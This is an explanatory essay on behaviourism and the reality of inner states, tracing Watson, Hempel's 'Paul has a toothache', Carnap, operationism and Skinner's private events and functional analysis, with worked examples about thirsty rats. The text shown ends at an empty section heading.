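# Must inner states affect behaviour to be real? The behaviourist debate from Watson to language models

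## Behaviourism and its claims about inner states, 1913 to 1945

Behaviourism is a family of views in psychology and philosophy which hold that the study of mind should start from what organisms do rather than from introspection. The American psychologist John B. Watson coined the name and launched the movement in 1913. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, it was immensely popular among psychologists from about the 1920s until cognitive science began to mature around 1960. Behaviourists never agreed about inner states such as thoughts, pains and drives. Some denied that such states exist, while others made the much weaker claim, easily confused with the first, that science could do without them.

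Take a rat that has had no water for a day. Someone puts a dish in the cage and the rat drinks. Most people would say that it drank because it was thirsty, and that remark runs together four questions:

1. Does the thirst exist, as something in the rat over and above the dry day and the drinking?
2. Does the thirst cause the drinking?
3. Does an explanation of the drinking need to mention it?
4. Can an observer detect it?

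An answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others. The thirst might exist but have no effects, if lack of water caused both the thirst and, by a separate route, the drinking. Philosophers call a state with causes but no effects epiphenomenal. T. H. Huxley, the Victorian biologist, thought that all mental states were like this, and compared the mind to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does not help to drive it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Or the thirst might cause the drinking, and a psychologist might still predict the drinking well from the number of hours without water. Even if a blood test could detect the thirst, the psychologist might not need to know about it to make the prediction.

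### To be real is to have causal powers

An old principle would link the first question to the second. In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea proposes that anything is real if it can affect something else or be affected by it, however slightly. *Causal Inheritance2*, a set of Eastern Illinois University notes on the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's work, quotes his shorter version: "To be real is to have causal powers." Kim named it Alexander's dictum, after the philosopher Samuel Alexander.

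The difference between the two wordings matters here. Plato's test counts an epiphenomenal thirst as real because the lack of water affects it, but Kim's seems to exclude it because it affects nothing.

Alexander's reasoning was less sweeping than the slogan. In *The Clue to Quality*, which the Gifford Archives reproduce, he mocked the epiphenomenal mind as "a species of noblesse" that lives off the work of its inferiors and is only for show. But his main complaint was that the doctrine gets the facts wrong. He argued that a neural process that stops carrying thought becomes a different neural process. He concluded that the mental process and its neural process are one thing, which has effects like any other. This may not refute Huxley. If a certain neural process always produces a certain mental state, then the process must have changed whenever the state is missing, and an epiphenomenalist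 can accept that.

Cowling's *Advice for Eleatics* states the principle as the claim that, necessarily, a thing exists if and only if it is causally active. Cowling then imagines a particle with no mass, no charge and no role in any physical law, which no possible instrument could detect. Most people would say that there could be such a particle but that nobody has reason to believe in one. Someone who holds the principle must say that there could not be one. The philosophers who took up behaviourism in the 1930s gave a third kind of answer, that the question has no meaning. Cowling would like the principle to be true but finds the case for it tenuous and the objections frustratingly strong. Numbers are an obvious difficulty, since they do not cause anything.

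A behaviourist need not accept any of this metaphysics. A psychologist can leave thirst out of a theory because nobody can measure it, or because the number of hours without water predicts behaviour just as well, without claiming that thirst is unreal. The principle does not lead to behaviourism either. Alexander held it and believed in minds, and Kim argued that anyone who believes in mental properties must take them to make a causal difference.

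### Watson against introspection

Watson objected to the method of the first experimental psychologists, who followed Wilhelm Wundt in Germany and trained observers to report the elements of their own experience. Different laboratories got different results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* mentions one notorious dispute between them, over whether people have thoughts without images.

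In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) complained that when psychologists cannot reproduce a result, they blame the observer's untrained introspection, whereas physicists look for a fault in the apparatus. He proposed to drop introspection and aim at prediction and control, which meant predicting the response from the stimulus and working out the stimulus from the response. The paper uses colour vision as an example. An experimenter feeds an animal when it approaches one coloured light and punishes it when it approaches another, until it reliably picks the first. A psychologist of the old school then wonders whether the animal sees two colours or two shades of grey. Watson would ask whether it is responding to wavelength or to intensity, which control experiments can answer. Human subjects could still talk in the laboratory, but Watson treated what they said as one more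 response, a shortcut that avoided a longer experiment with rewards and punishments.

In his 1913 paper, Watson wrote that one can assume the presence or absence of consciousness anywhere in the animal kingdom without changing the problems of behaviour at all. This answers the question of whether consciousness is needed to explain behaviour. He left open whether anything purely mental would remain once psychology had done its work, writing, "I confess I do not know."

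This is close to what later writers call methodological behaviourism, the view that a science of psychology may use only publicly observable data, whatever else exists. It derives this rule for scientists from one answer to the fourth question, that other people cannot observe a mental state. It leaves open whether the state exists and whether it causes anything. Strictly, it even leaves open whether an explanation needs the state, because a scientist can infer a hidden quantity from public data. Two later behaviourists, Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, inferred such quantities, which psychologists call intervening variables. Hull's theory places a drive and a habit strength between the stimulus and the response.

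Watson did not stay neutral for long. In a footnote to the same 1913 paper, he raised the hypothesis that thinking consists of faint versions of muscular acts, above all the movements of speech. If so, he added, mental imagery is a luxury with no function, "even if it really exists". In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, Watson (1920) extended the theory from the larynx to the whole body, partly because deaf people who sign seem to think with their hands. Another contributor to the symposium had described behaviourists as people who admit that mental states exist but prefer to ignore them. Watson called this a serious misunderstanding and replied that behaviourists ignore mental states in the sense that chemistry ignores alchemy. This effectively denies that mental states exist, though Watson still accepted thinking as a bodily movement too small to see. The denial is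 hard to reconcile with his "I do not know" of seven years earlier.

Edward Titchener, the leading introspectionist in the United States, had asked how a behaviourist could know that these movements occur. Watson replied with a story about a cigarette case that opens by a secret spring. A friend fiddles with it for two minutes in plain view and fails to open it, then takes it into another room and comes out half an hour later with the case open and undamaged. Nobody supposes that anything mysterious happened in the other room. By the same logic, Watson argued, if a man sits still for an hour and then gives a sensible account of how he would live without his arms, he has been talking to himself.

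Watson also had a little direct evidence. His colleague Karl Lashley had recorded tongue movements while a subject whispered a sentence and then silently thought it. The two tracings matched except in size, but the match disappeared when the subject did some other work in between. Watson attributed this to the many combinations of muscles that can produce one word. He may have been right, but then a mismatch no longer counts against the theory, and a match counts for less than it seemed to. Even a perfect match would show only that small movements accompany silent thought, not that the thought is the movement.

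Watson conceded that closer knowledge of thinking would have to wait for instruments that seemed far off. On his account, a silent thought was hidden only because those instruments did not yet exist.

### What "Paul has a toothache" means

Meanwhile, a group of philosophers reached a more radical position through a theory of meaning. The logical positivists, including Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, held that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. Carnap applied this to the mind in "Psychology in Physical Language" (1932). He argued that the statement that a man is excited has the same content as a statement about his body and how it is disposed to react. Any further content would be untestable, and the positivists considered untestable claims meaningless.

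Hempel's 1935 paper on the logical analysis of psychology is the clearest version. It begins with a thermometer. To say that the temperature is 23.4 degrees, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, is to say nothing except that the mercury stands level with a certain mark and that other instruments give matching readings. Hempel then turned to the statement "Paul has a toothache" and listed some of the conditions under which people would accept it:

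- Paul weeps and makes certain gestures.
- Asked what is the matter, Paul says "I have a toothache".
- A closer look reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp.
- Paul's blood pressure, digestion and speed of reaction change in certain ways.
- Certain processes occur in Paul's central nervous system.

The list is partial, but a full one would give the statement's entire meaning, and "toothache" is an abbreviation for that full list. The tests are not signs of a separate ache behind them. Hempel compared this to a watch that runs well. It would be absurd to treat the movement of the hands as a mere symptom of the watch's "running", or to ask where the running went when the watch stopped.

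Only the first two conditions are behaviour in the everyday sense. A dentist has to look for the third, and the last two need instruments. Hempel was defending a thesis about the language of physics, and a toothache that Paul conceals from friends can still show up in a nerve. The editor's introduction to Hempel (2000), a collection of the essays, describes an odd feature of the position. Logic alone was supposed to guarantee that some physical sentence is equivalent to the toothache sentence, but science had to discover which one.

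Suppose two rats are alike in every test that anyone could ever run, down to the last nerve cell, but someone claims that only one of them has a further inner thirst. A positivist would call this claim meaningless, whereas the natural reaction is that it might be true though nobody will ever know. On the positivist view, people can be ignorant of whether a claim is true only if they understand it, and understanding it means knowing what observation would count for or against it. A. J. Ayer, who brought the doctrine to English readers in 1936, gave the example of mountains on the far side of the moon. Nobody could then go and look, but the claim that they existed was meaningful because everyone knew what looking would involve. Nobody can describe any such observation for the extra thirst. In a passage reproduced in notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011), Ayer concluded that statements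 about a reality beyond all possible sense-experience have no literal significance. On this view, denying the extra thirst is no more correct than affirming it. Someone who holds Alexander's principle, by contrast, thinks that the idea of a thirst with no effects makes perfect sense but that no such thirst exists.

Carnap and Hempel held logical behaviourism, the view that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about behaviour or dispositions to behave. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A logical behaviourist says that Paul's toothache exists, since the test conditions hold, and that an observer can in principle always detect it. An explanation may mention the toothache as shorthand for those conditions, but would lose nothing by listing them instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a cause must be distinct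 from its effect, and gives the example of a belief about a dental appointment. If believing that the appointment is at two partly consists in turning up at two, the belief cannot cause the arrival. Similarly, if being thirsty just is being disposed to drink, thirst does not explain drinking as one event explains another.

### Operationism

A similar doctrine arose in physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which scientists measure it. He was drawing on Einstein's work on time. Physicists before Einstein had assumed for centuries that it makes sense to call two distant events simultaneous, without asking how anyone would check. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, also at Harvard, applied Bridgman's idea to psychology in 1935 and treated telling things apart as the basic operation. On this view, to say that a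 listener has different sensations of two tones is to say that the listener responds differently to them under stated conditions.

Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that two measuring procedures define two concepts, even if their results always agree, so length by ruler and length by light beam are strictly different things. By the same reasoning, the hours a rat has gone without water define one thirst and the volume it drinks defines another. On this view, a psychologist can find out whether the two numbers rise together, but cannot go on to ask whether they measure the same thirst.

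### Symptoms, definitions and the positivists' retreat

Most people feel that something has gone wrong by this point, and the usual explanation is that the positivists mistook evidence for meaning. Weeping is a sign of toothache, not the toothache itself. A teaching exercise from the University of Vermont tests whether the conditions on Hempel's list are necessary for a toothache, sufficient, or both. Taken singly, the outward conditions seem to be neither. Paul may have a toothache and keep quiet about it, or weep and complain without one to get out of work. A decayed tooth can be painless. The thermometer example also counts against Hempel, because people say that a faulty thermometer gives the wrong temperature, which would make no sense if the temperature were simply the reading.

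Hempel could fairly reply that a full list would catch the malingerer, who would fail the tests on the nervous system. But nobody in 1935 knew which nervous processes go with toothache, though people had used the word correctly for centuries. To find out which processes belong on the list, a physiologist must first identify people with toothache in some other way and then examine their nervous systems. The result looks like a discovery about toothache rather than an analysis of what the word already meant.

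Philosophers in the 1950s also objected that behavioural definitions of inner states are circular. A thirsty rat drinks from a dish only if it takes the liquid to be water, so a definition of thirst in terms of drinking has to include something like a belief. A behavioural definition of that belief in turn has to include what the rat wants.

The positivists themselves found serious faults in the verifiability requirement. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap admitted that it had been too narrow and had excluded legitimate scientific sentences along with metaphysics. He wanted to modify the requirement rather than abandon it. A scientific sentence yields endless predictions, and no one can check them all, so he replaced verification with confirmation that increases by degrees.

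The same paper deals with a difficulty in defining dispositions such as thirst. Suppose a rat is defined as thirsty if and only if the statement "if it has water, it drinks" is true of it. In the logic that Carnap used, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so every rat without water counts as thirsty, even one that has just drunk its fill. Carnap's own example was a wooden match that burnt up without ever touching water, which the same kind of definition makes soluble. He solved this by moving the condition to the front: if a rat has water, then it is thirsty if and only if it drinks. This rule classifies rats with water correctly and leaves the rest unclassified. Scientists can add further rules of the same form, such as one for blood samples, but each covers only its own test situation, and "thirsty" never becomes a mere abbreviation for any of them.

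Once meaning was partial in this way, the translation programme no longer had a purpose. Carnap and Hempel came to think that psychological terms work like the theoretical terms of physics, which observation supports only loosely and together with the rest of a theory. By 1958 Hempel was asking whether a theory needs such terms at all, a question about explanation rather than meaning. Nobody can therefore dismiss talk of an inner state as nonsense just because no single test defines it, though this does not prove that any particular inner state exists.

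B. F. Skinner, then a psychologist at Indiana University, objected to operationism on different grounds in 1945. He thought that Stevens and others had kept the old division between a public world and a private mental one, and had merely agreed to study the public one. Skinner's alternative, radical behaviourism, holds that events inside the skin are physical and follow the same laws as public behaviour, and that no separate mental realm exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a blend of the other kinds of behaviourism, including methodological behaviourism. But Skinner opposed methodological behaviourism in the narrower sense, and thought that a science of behaviour had to deal with toothaches. On his view, Paul's toothache exists as an event in Paul's body to which normally only Paul responds. Skinner did not think the toothache was needed to explain what Paul does,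 because the toothache, like his weeping, must itself be explained, and the search for causes has to continue into the environment and Paul's history.

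## Skinner on private events and the limits of instruments, 1945 to 1953

Skinner's *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* (1945) appeared in a symposium on operationism in *Psychological Review*. Carnap and Hempel had asked what "Paul has a toothache" means, but Skinner asked how children learn to say "my tooth aches" from people who cannot feel the tooth. He thought operationists had failed to separate the logic of reference from the facts about how people use language, and that behaviourists had never finished their own account of what people say about themselves.

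Colour words are easier to explain. In his 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), Skinner described how a child learns to say "red". Adults approve when the child says it in front of something red, and withhold approval otherwise. Their approval is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. Eventually red things prompt the word and other things do not, and Skinner would then say that red things control the response. The method fails if either the child or the adults are colour-blind. With a child's toothache, all adults are in the position of the colour-blind teacher. They can inspect the tooth, so they can teach "my tooth is broken" the way they teach "red", but they have no such contact with whatever makes the child say "aches".

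In his rejoinder to the other contributors, Skinner maintained that "my toothache is just as physical as my typewriter, though not public". The B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes the remark from his collection *Cumulative Record*.

Skinner did think that privacy raises two problems. The first is access. A psychologist normally explains a remark by pointing to the stimulus that prompted it, but Skinner observed that with a toothache, people infer the stimulus. A science of behaviour is supposed to predict the response from independent knowledge of the stimulus. The second is teaching. Skinner asked how anyone can reinforce the word "toothache" appropriately without contact with the tooth.

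### Four ways to teach a word for a private event

Parents obviously do solve the problem of teaching somehow, and Skinner's 1945 paper describes four ways in which they might do it.

People can teach words for private events by relying on the public events that usually accompany them. Skinner gave the example of a blind man who learns the names of objects on a tray from a teacher who can see them. The man identifies the objects by touch, and the lessons work because the look and feel of each object go together. In the same way, a parent who sees a child take a hard knock can teach the child to say "that hurts". But knocks and pains do not go together as reliably as the look and feel of a spoon, because some hard knocks hardly hurt and some pains occur without any visible event.

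Stocco, Thompson and Hart (2014), in *Teaching tacting of private events based on public accompaniments*, built a laboratory model of this method. ("Tacting" is Skinner's term for naming or describing what one is in contact with.) Only the participant could observe one set of stimuli, which stood in for sensations. An experimenter tried to teach names for them using a second set that both could observe. The participants' reports depended on how closely the two sets corresponded, on the rule for reinforcement and on the audience. In some cases the reports followed the public stimuli alone, so participants seemed to be describing something private when they were describing only what the experimenter could already see. This was less likely when the public stimuli were more complex and the experimenter had a history with them that the participant did not share. The researchers could detect the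 error because they had arranged the "private" stimuli themselves, which a parent teaching a child to report a toothache cannot do. Rajagopal, Nicholson and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching children with autism to tact private events based on public accompaniments*, evaluated the method with real sensations of touch.

Parents can also go by the child's other responses to the private event. A child with a toothache holds its jaw and cries, and a child with an itch scratches or squirms, without being taught to. Skinner thought that people usually learn "toothache" this way, since few parents examine the tooth. But a child may hold its jaw because of an earache. Once people can talk, they can also report a sensation they don't have. Skinner's 1953 example is someone who gets out of an unpleasant task by claiming to have a headache, a claim nobody can successfully challenge.

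A different method starts from words for the child's own visible behaviour. A parent sees a child running and teaches it to say "I'm running", but the child also feels its muscles and joints moving. These feelings alone can come to control the words, so that even in the dark people can say what they are doing. Skinner suggested that the same thing happens when behaviour shrinks until nobody else can notice it. People who say "I said to myself" are responding to stimulation like that of ordinary speech, only fainter.

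Skinner was less sure about remarks such as "I was on the point of going home at three o'clock". In the 1953 book he proposed that this may mean roughly that the speaker noticed events of the sort that usually come before going home. He admitted that this does not say what the events are. Speech can occur on a very small scale because it needs no physical objects, but it is hard to see what a very small-scale version of going home would be. So he offered another reading, in which the speaker is describing circumstances, such as a late hour and a dull party, that would let anyone who knew them predict that the speaker would go home. The wording is the same in both cases, and the speaker may not know which reading is right.

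Finally, people describe private events with words for public things that resemble them. They call themselves agitated or ebullient, words that also describe liquids. Skinner considered the vocabulary of emotion almost wholly metaphorical. The community has the least control over this use of words, because a speaker may choose a word for a resemblance that nobody else would have picked, and no one can correct the choice.

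The method also raises doubt about what such words refer to. Skinner later treated "I am depressed" as a response to some event inside the organism. *A Non-mediational Approach to Emotions and Feelings* objects that this confuses a concept with an event that nobody has yet observed. The objection seems stronger for depression than for toothache. A toothache has a place and a time of onset, but someone can be depressed for months without any single event lasting the whole time.

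This affects what people know about themselves, as well as what they can tell others. Skinner argued in 1953 that people may never draw a distinction until something makes them draw it. The physical world trains some responses to the body without other people's help. Someone learning to throw a ball, for example, gets the timing right because bad throws miss. But people learn to describe what is going on inside them only from others, who can teach only the distinctions they have some way of checking. The difficulty of checking therefore makes others mistrust a report and also leaves the speaker ignorant of what is going on inside. This contradicts the usual view that people know their feelings perfectly well and struggle only to convey them.

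Skinner also drew a stronger conclusion, in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces: "A differential reinforcement cannot be made contingent upon the property of privacy." That is, nobody can reward a child for naming an event that has no connection with anything public, though such an event might still exist. In 1953 he allowed that people are free to assume nonphysical events that only the person having them can observe, but said that anyone who does so must explain how that person came to describe them.

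### What instruments would leave unexplained

Skinner argued in 1945 that "the problem of privacy cannot be wholly solved by instrumental invasion", though he noted that many people expected better physiological techniques to solve it. However clearly a laboratory exposes the internal events, he wrote in a passage from *Cumulative Record* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2023), "in the normal verbal episode they are quite private". He added that exposing them does not solve the problem of "how the community achieves the necessary contingency of reinforcement".

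Skinner conceded, with the word "wholly", that instruments could solve part of the problem. Suppose a scanner shows a certain pattern of nerve activity whenever Paul says that his tooth aches. A psychologist can now point to a stimulus for Paul's remark, and might even predict the remark before Paul makes it. This would solve much of the problem of access.

Skinner denied that the scan would explain how this activity came to control these words. Paul's parents had no scanner, so they relied on his swollen cheek and his groans to teach him the words, which are only as precise as those signs allowed. Someone taught differently might have the same nerve activity and call it a sore jaw. The scan would look the same for both people, so it could not explain why they describe it differently.

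Baum (2011), in *Behaviorism, Private Events, and the Molar View of Behavior*, takes Skinner to be making a more practical point. On this reading, what Baum calls an antiprivacy machine, which would display a person's thoughts on a screen, would be available in the laboratory but not in everyday life. But Baum's quotation from Skinner stops just before the sentence about reinforcement. With that sentence included, Skinner's objection would apply even to a machine that everyone carried, at least for people who had learned to talk before it existed. It might not apply to a child who grew up with the machine, since a parent could look at the screen before agreeing that a tooth ached. Skinner's argument does not rule out teaching a more exact vocabulary in this way.

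*On the Origin of Interoception* reviews an experiment from drug research in which two pigeons also learned to communicate their internal state to each other and to three more birds. An experimenter who gives a pigeon a drug knows roughly what state it is in, and can reward it only for the correct signal. So ordinary reports of private events seem to be vague because the teacher doesn't know what state the learner is in, not because such events are impossible to name exactly. The article on emotions quotes Skinner as writing that if psychologists could identify the events behind "I am depressed" and produce them at will, they could predict and control the remark as well as they can responses to external stimuli.

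### The moving line of 1953

Skinner was more hopeful about instruments in chapter 17 of *Science and Human Behavior*. He wrote that the line between public and private moves whenever someone finds a new way to make a private event public. Like Watson, he gave the examples of slight movements of the speech organs and, in deaf people who sign, of the fingers. An instrument could amplify these movements until other people could observe them. Skinner also thought that people might use the amplified signal themselves, for instance in creative thinking, much as they already use notes on paper. He concluded that the "problem of privacy may, therefore, eventually be solved by technical advances."

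Although this looks like a retraction of what he had said eight years earlier, Skinner immediately added that private events would still matter to organisms that had no instrument to amplify them, and that the question of how organisms react to these events would remain even if everyone could observe them. He seems to have meant only the problem of access by "the problem of privacy" in 1953, whereas in 1945 he had included the problem of teaching. If so, he held in both texts that instruments can expose private events and that exposure does not explain how people respond to them. The question he left open in 1953 is broader, though, because it covers everything people do in response to private events, including much that has nothing to do with words.

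His discussion of seeing in the same chapter supports this reading. A physiologist can trace the pattern of a rainbow from the eye through the optic nerve to the brain, but Skinner thought this did almost nothing to explain how someone sees the rainbow. He held that seeing is something a person does in response to a stimulus, and that a copy of the rainbow in the brain would just be one more thing to respond to. By this reasoning, even a perfect picture of the pattern in someone's brain would leave the response unexplained. The argument is less persuasive against a physiologist who also traces how the pattern leads to speech and movement, because that would explain the response.

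### Private events as causes

Skinner's account of toothache reports requires private events to have effects. The inflamed tooth stimulates the child, and after some training this stimulation helps to prompt the child to say "my tooth aches". If it had no such effect, the child would be responding only to things its parents could also observe, as some participants in Stocco and colleagues' experiment did. The toothache therefore has the causal powers that Kim's test of reality requires. Skinner's account would not work for a mind like Huxley's steam whistle, because a mental state with no effects cannot prompt anyone to mention it. People's remarks about such states would need some other cause.

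This is why Skinner objected to psychologists who proposed to study verbal reports instead of sensations. He argued in 1953 that "the report itself is only half the story," because a report is a response and psychologists still have to find out what it is a response to. Steven Hayes, in the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Behaviorism and Private Events*, explains that Skinner did not think public agreement guaranteed objectivity either, since a whole group of observers can share a bias. For Skinner, an observation is scientific if the event, rather than the audience or the observer's wishes, controls what the observer says, and a private observation can in principle meet that standard.

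Yet in the same 1953 book, Skinner argues that psychologists can leave inner causes out. If the environment fixes the inner state and the inner state fixes behaviour, they can study behaviour as a function of the environment alone. This is not an outright contradiction. A domino in the middle of a row knocks over the next one, but someone who has seen the first domino fall can predict that the last will fall without looking at those in between.

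The toothache does not fit this picture well, however. In chapter 17 Skinner counted as environment any event that can affect the organism, and pointed out that some of these events happen inside the skin. That makes the inflamed tooth one of the causes from which an explanation starts. Skinner saw the difficulty. If observers cannot get at some of these causes, he asked in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, "what becomes of a functional analysis?" He could have traced the inflammation further back, to sugar and neglected brushing, but nobody knows such a history in enough detail to predict that the tooth will start to hurt on Tuesday afternoon. The child's training does not help either, because it explains why the child says "aches" but not why the child says it on Tuesday. In practice, then, an explanation of the report has to mention the private stimulus or leave the timing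 unexplained.

Skinner gave private thoughts a smaller role than private sensations. In chapter 17 he wrote that the private event is "at best no more than a link in a causal ...", and usually not even that. Suppose a dinner bell makes a man think of dinner and also makes his mouth water. Skinner argued that the thought may be just another effect of the bell and not the cause of the saliva. He added that nobody can show that the thought would produce saliva regardless of any earlier event, because the man will not think of dinner unless something makes him. Skinner was right that the thought might do nothing, but this reason is weak, since every link in a causal chain has earlier causes. To find out whether the thought matters, someone would have to change it while keeping the bell the same.

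Some of Skinner's own examples suggest that thoughts do matter. He asked readers to imagine a cube that is painted red on all six faces and cut into 27 smaller cubes, and to work out how many of these have three red faces, two, one and none. (The answers are 8, 12, 6 and 1.) The problem can be solved in words, but Skinner thought it easier for people who can picture the small cubes and count them. He said that private seeing may produce stimuli that help with the next step. Here the private event helps the solver reach the answer, although Skinner would add that the solver's history explains why they can picture cubes so well.

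In *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?*, Overskeid (2018) discusses another case from the 1953 book, in which someone notices a faint haze at the edge of a forest. The person walks on if it is fog and runs to raise the alarm if it is smoke, but may do neither before deciding which it is. Overskeid remarks that the interpretation seems to do more to start the behaviour than the haze does. Skinner later held that private events "may be called causes, but not initiating causes", and Overskeid complains that nobody has fully explained the difference. If an initiating cause is one that has no causes of its own, environmental events do not qualify either. If it is one that an experimenter can change directly, private events failed to qualify in 1953 only because nobody yet had the means to do so.

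## Skinner's argument that inner causes can be left out, 1953

Skinner made his general case against inner causes in chapter 3 of *Science and Human Behavior*. His example is someone who finds a glass of water in a room. Skinner listed conditions that make the person more likely to drink, including a long time without water, a hot room, hard exercise, salty food and loss of blood. Getting the person to drink a great deal beforehand brings the probability close to zero. Psychologists can observe all these conditions and change most of them. Skinner used the term "functional analysis" for the attempt to explain behaviour as a function of such conditions.

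He then considered the remark that the person drinks because of thirst. This suggests a causal chain with three links: something that happens to the organism from outside, such as going without water; an inner condition, thirst; and the drinking. If the first link fixes the second and the second fixes the third, then the first fixes the third. With E for the environment, I for the inner state and B for behaviour:

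I = f(E) and B = g(I), so B = g(f(E)).

Suppose each hour without water adds two units of thirst to a rat, and the rat drinks half a millilitre for each unit. After six hours it has twelve units of thirst and drinks six millilitres. A psychologist could predict the same amount without referring to thirst, using the rule that a rat drinks one millilitre for every hour without water.

Skinner's objection to inner states was that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning that an explanation of behaviour does not need them. He did not deny that they exist. In a passage of *About Behaviorism* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he wrote that the organism "is, of course, not empty". In the three-link argument, he placed thirst in the middle of a causal chain, so he granted, at least for the sake of argument, that it exists and causes the drinking.

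The same algebra would also let us leave out the environment. Anyone who could measure the rat's twelve units of thirst could predict the six millilitres without knowing how many hours it had gone without water. Skinner admitted that independent information about thirst would be the better kind of variable, because thirst is a present condition and the lack of water may be in the past. He set it aside because such information was "seldom, if ever, available". Much later he described an everyday case in which it is available. When people offer a friend a glass of water, they ask whether the friend is thirsty, not how long ago the friend last drank. "The answer tells us all we need to know," he wrote in *Recent Issues*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. He thought that an experiment needs a better measure than the friend's answer, but this is an objection about measurement, and the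 causal chain itself gives no reason to prefer deprivation to thirst as a predictor.

### Redundant states, idle states and weak spots

An inner state that the environment completely fixes, like the rat's thirst above, is redundant for predicting behaviour. Thirst does affect drinking, but a psychologist who knows how many hours the rat has gone without water, and the rule relating those hours to drinking, can predict just as accurately without considering thirst.

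An inner state is idle if it has no effect on behaviour. Suppose lack of water makes a rat thirsty and also makes it drink, but the thirst does not cause the drinking. A psychologist who could detect the thirst could still use it to predict the drinking without knowing how long the rat had gone without water, just as a driver can use a fuel gauge to predict when the car will stop, even though the gauge does not power the car. If the psychologist knew how long the rat had gone without water, they could ignore the thirst.

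Skinner's argument does not cover a state that depends only partly on the environment. He acknowledged this limit when he wrote that his conclusion holds "unless there is a weak spot in our causal chain". As an invented example of a weak spot, suppose that 90% of rats are thirsty after a day without water, as are 10% of rats that have had water. Thirsty rats drink from a dish 80% of the time and other rats 10% of the time, whether or not they have had water.

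| | Thirsty | Not thirsty | Total that drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rats without water | 90, of which 72 drink | 10, of which 1 drinks | 73 |
| 100 rats with water | 10, of which 8 drink | 90, of which 9 drink | 17 |

A psychologist who knows only the rats' history will give a rat a 73% chance of drinking if it has gone without water and a 17% chance if it has not. One who knows only whether a rat is thirsty will give it an 80% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it is not. If both guess which of the 200 rats will drink, the first will guess correctly for 156 rats and the second for 170. The first does especially badly with a rat that has gone without water but is not thirsty, giving it a 73% chance of drinking when the true figure is 10%. Knowing the rats' history as well would not improve the second psychologist's guesses.

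Skinner allowed that either link might be weak, but thirst predicts drinking better than deprivation does only if the link between deprivation and thirst is weak. If every deprived rat were thirsty and no other rat were, the probability of drinking would be 0.8 for deprived rats and 0.1 for the rest, the same as for thirsty rats and the rest. Thirsty rats would still not always drink, but this would limit predictions from thirst and from deprivation equally.

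Skinner could reasonably have replied that the ten rats that were thirsty despite having water may have eaten salty food, and that the ten that were not thirsty despite a day without water may have spent it somewhere cool. He insisted that adequate prediction requires information about all the relevant variables. If outside conditions determined thirst exactly, a psychologist who knew all of them could ignore the thirst, but one who knew only some would still predict better by measuring it.

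In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) reported behaviour in mice that exposes what looks like a real weak spot in Skinner's argument. They made mice both hungry and thirsty, held their heads still and put a water spout and a liquid-food spout within equal reach. A certain smell meant that both were available, and the mouse's first lick decided which it got. The mice stayed with one reward for a run of trials and then suddenly switched, rather than satisfying one need completely before turning to the other or alternating regularly. When the two needs were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of the runs fitted a process in which a switch is equally likely on every trial of a run.

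The researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once. The activity in the second before the smell predicted the coming choice with high accuracy, although the mouse could not yet know when the smell would come or whether it would mean a reward. A behaviourist could predict most choices without the neurons, because the mouse usually repeats its last choice, which anyone can observe. But that method fails at every switch, and Richman and colleagues tested their predictions on trials around the switches. They modelled the switches as caused by noise in the brain. An unmeasured outside event may have triggered each one, but a psychologist who wanted to leave out the inner state would have to find those events.

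### Inner causes that explain too little

The three-link argument does not by itself favour the environment, so Skinner's case depends largely on his other complaints. One was that people often infer an inner cause from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In his 1953 book he mocked the explanations that a professor goes to the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, and forgets to set the reading because it has slipped his mind. Skinner thought scientists did this too. During the First World War, people explained a disorder among soldiers as "shell shock", meaning that explosions had damaged the nervous system, without direct evidence of any damage. Similarly, if the only evidence of an animal's thirst is that it drinks, thirst does not explain the drinking. If the evidence is that it has not drunk for a long time, the explanation still relies on the animal's history.

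Circularity is a good objection to many explanations, but it does not apply to all inferred causes. Skinner said that early physiologists' inferences about the nervous system were legitimate as theories and only failed to explain the behaviour they were based on. That leaves open whether an inferred state can explain other behaviour. Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, was suspicious of this too, and complained that psychologists use people's performance on mental tests to explain what they do elsewhere. Such an explanation may be poor, but it is not circular, because people could behave differently elsewhere from how their test performance predicts.

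Skinner accepted unobserved events when he thought the evidence was good enough. In the same book he pointed out that someone who tosses a penny into the air must also push the earth down slightly. Nobody can measure the movement, but physicists accept it because laws tested elsewhere require it. By that standard, an inferred thirst is acceptable if it has independent support. Killeen (1984), in *Emergent behaviorism*, concluded that Skinner's only valid objections were to specious explanations, such as circular or incomplete ones. He added that behaviourist vocabulary does not prevent them. A psychologist who replaces "the rat expects food" with "the rat makes a private response" may have no better evidence than before.

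Skinner also complained that inner causes themselves need explaining. Saying that a man stole a loaf because he was hungry doesn't explain why he was hungry. Skinner thought that whatever conditions made the man hungry would be enough to explain the theft. Killeen objected that every cause has earlier causes. If the man was hungry because he had lost his job, someone can ask why he lost it. *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science* (Hayes and Brownstein, 1986) quotes the answer Skinner had given to the same objection in 1974. He agreed that the search could go back almost for ever, and said that it should stop where "effective action can be taken". He thought that point was never in the mind, so his complaint depends on whether anyone can act on inner states directly.

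### Control as well as prediction

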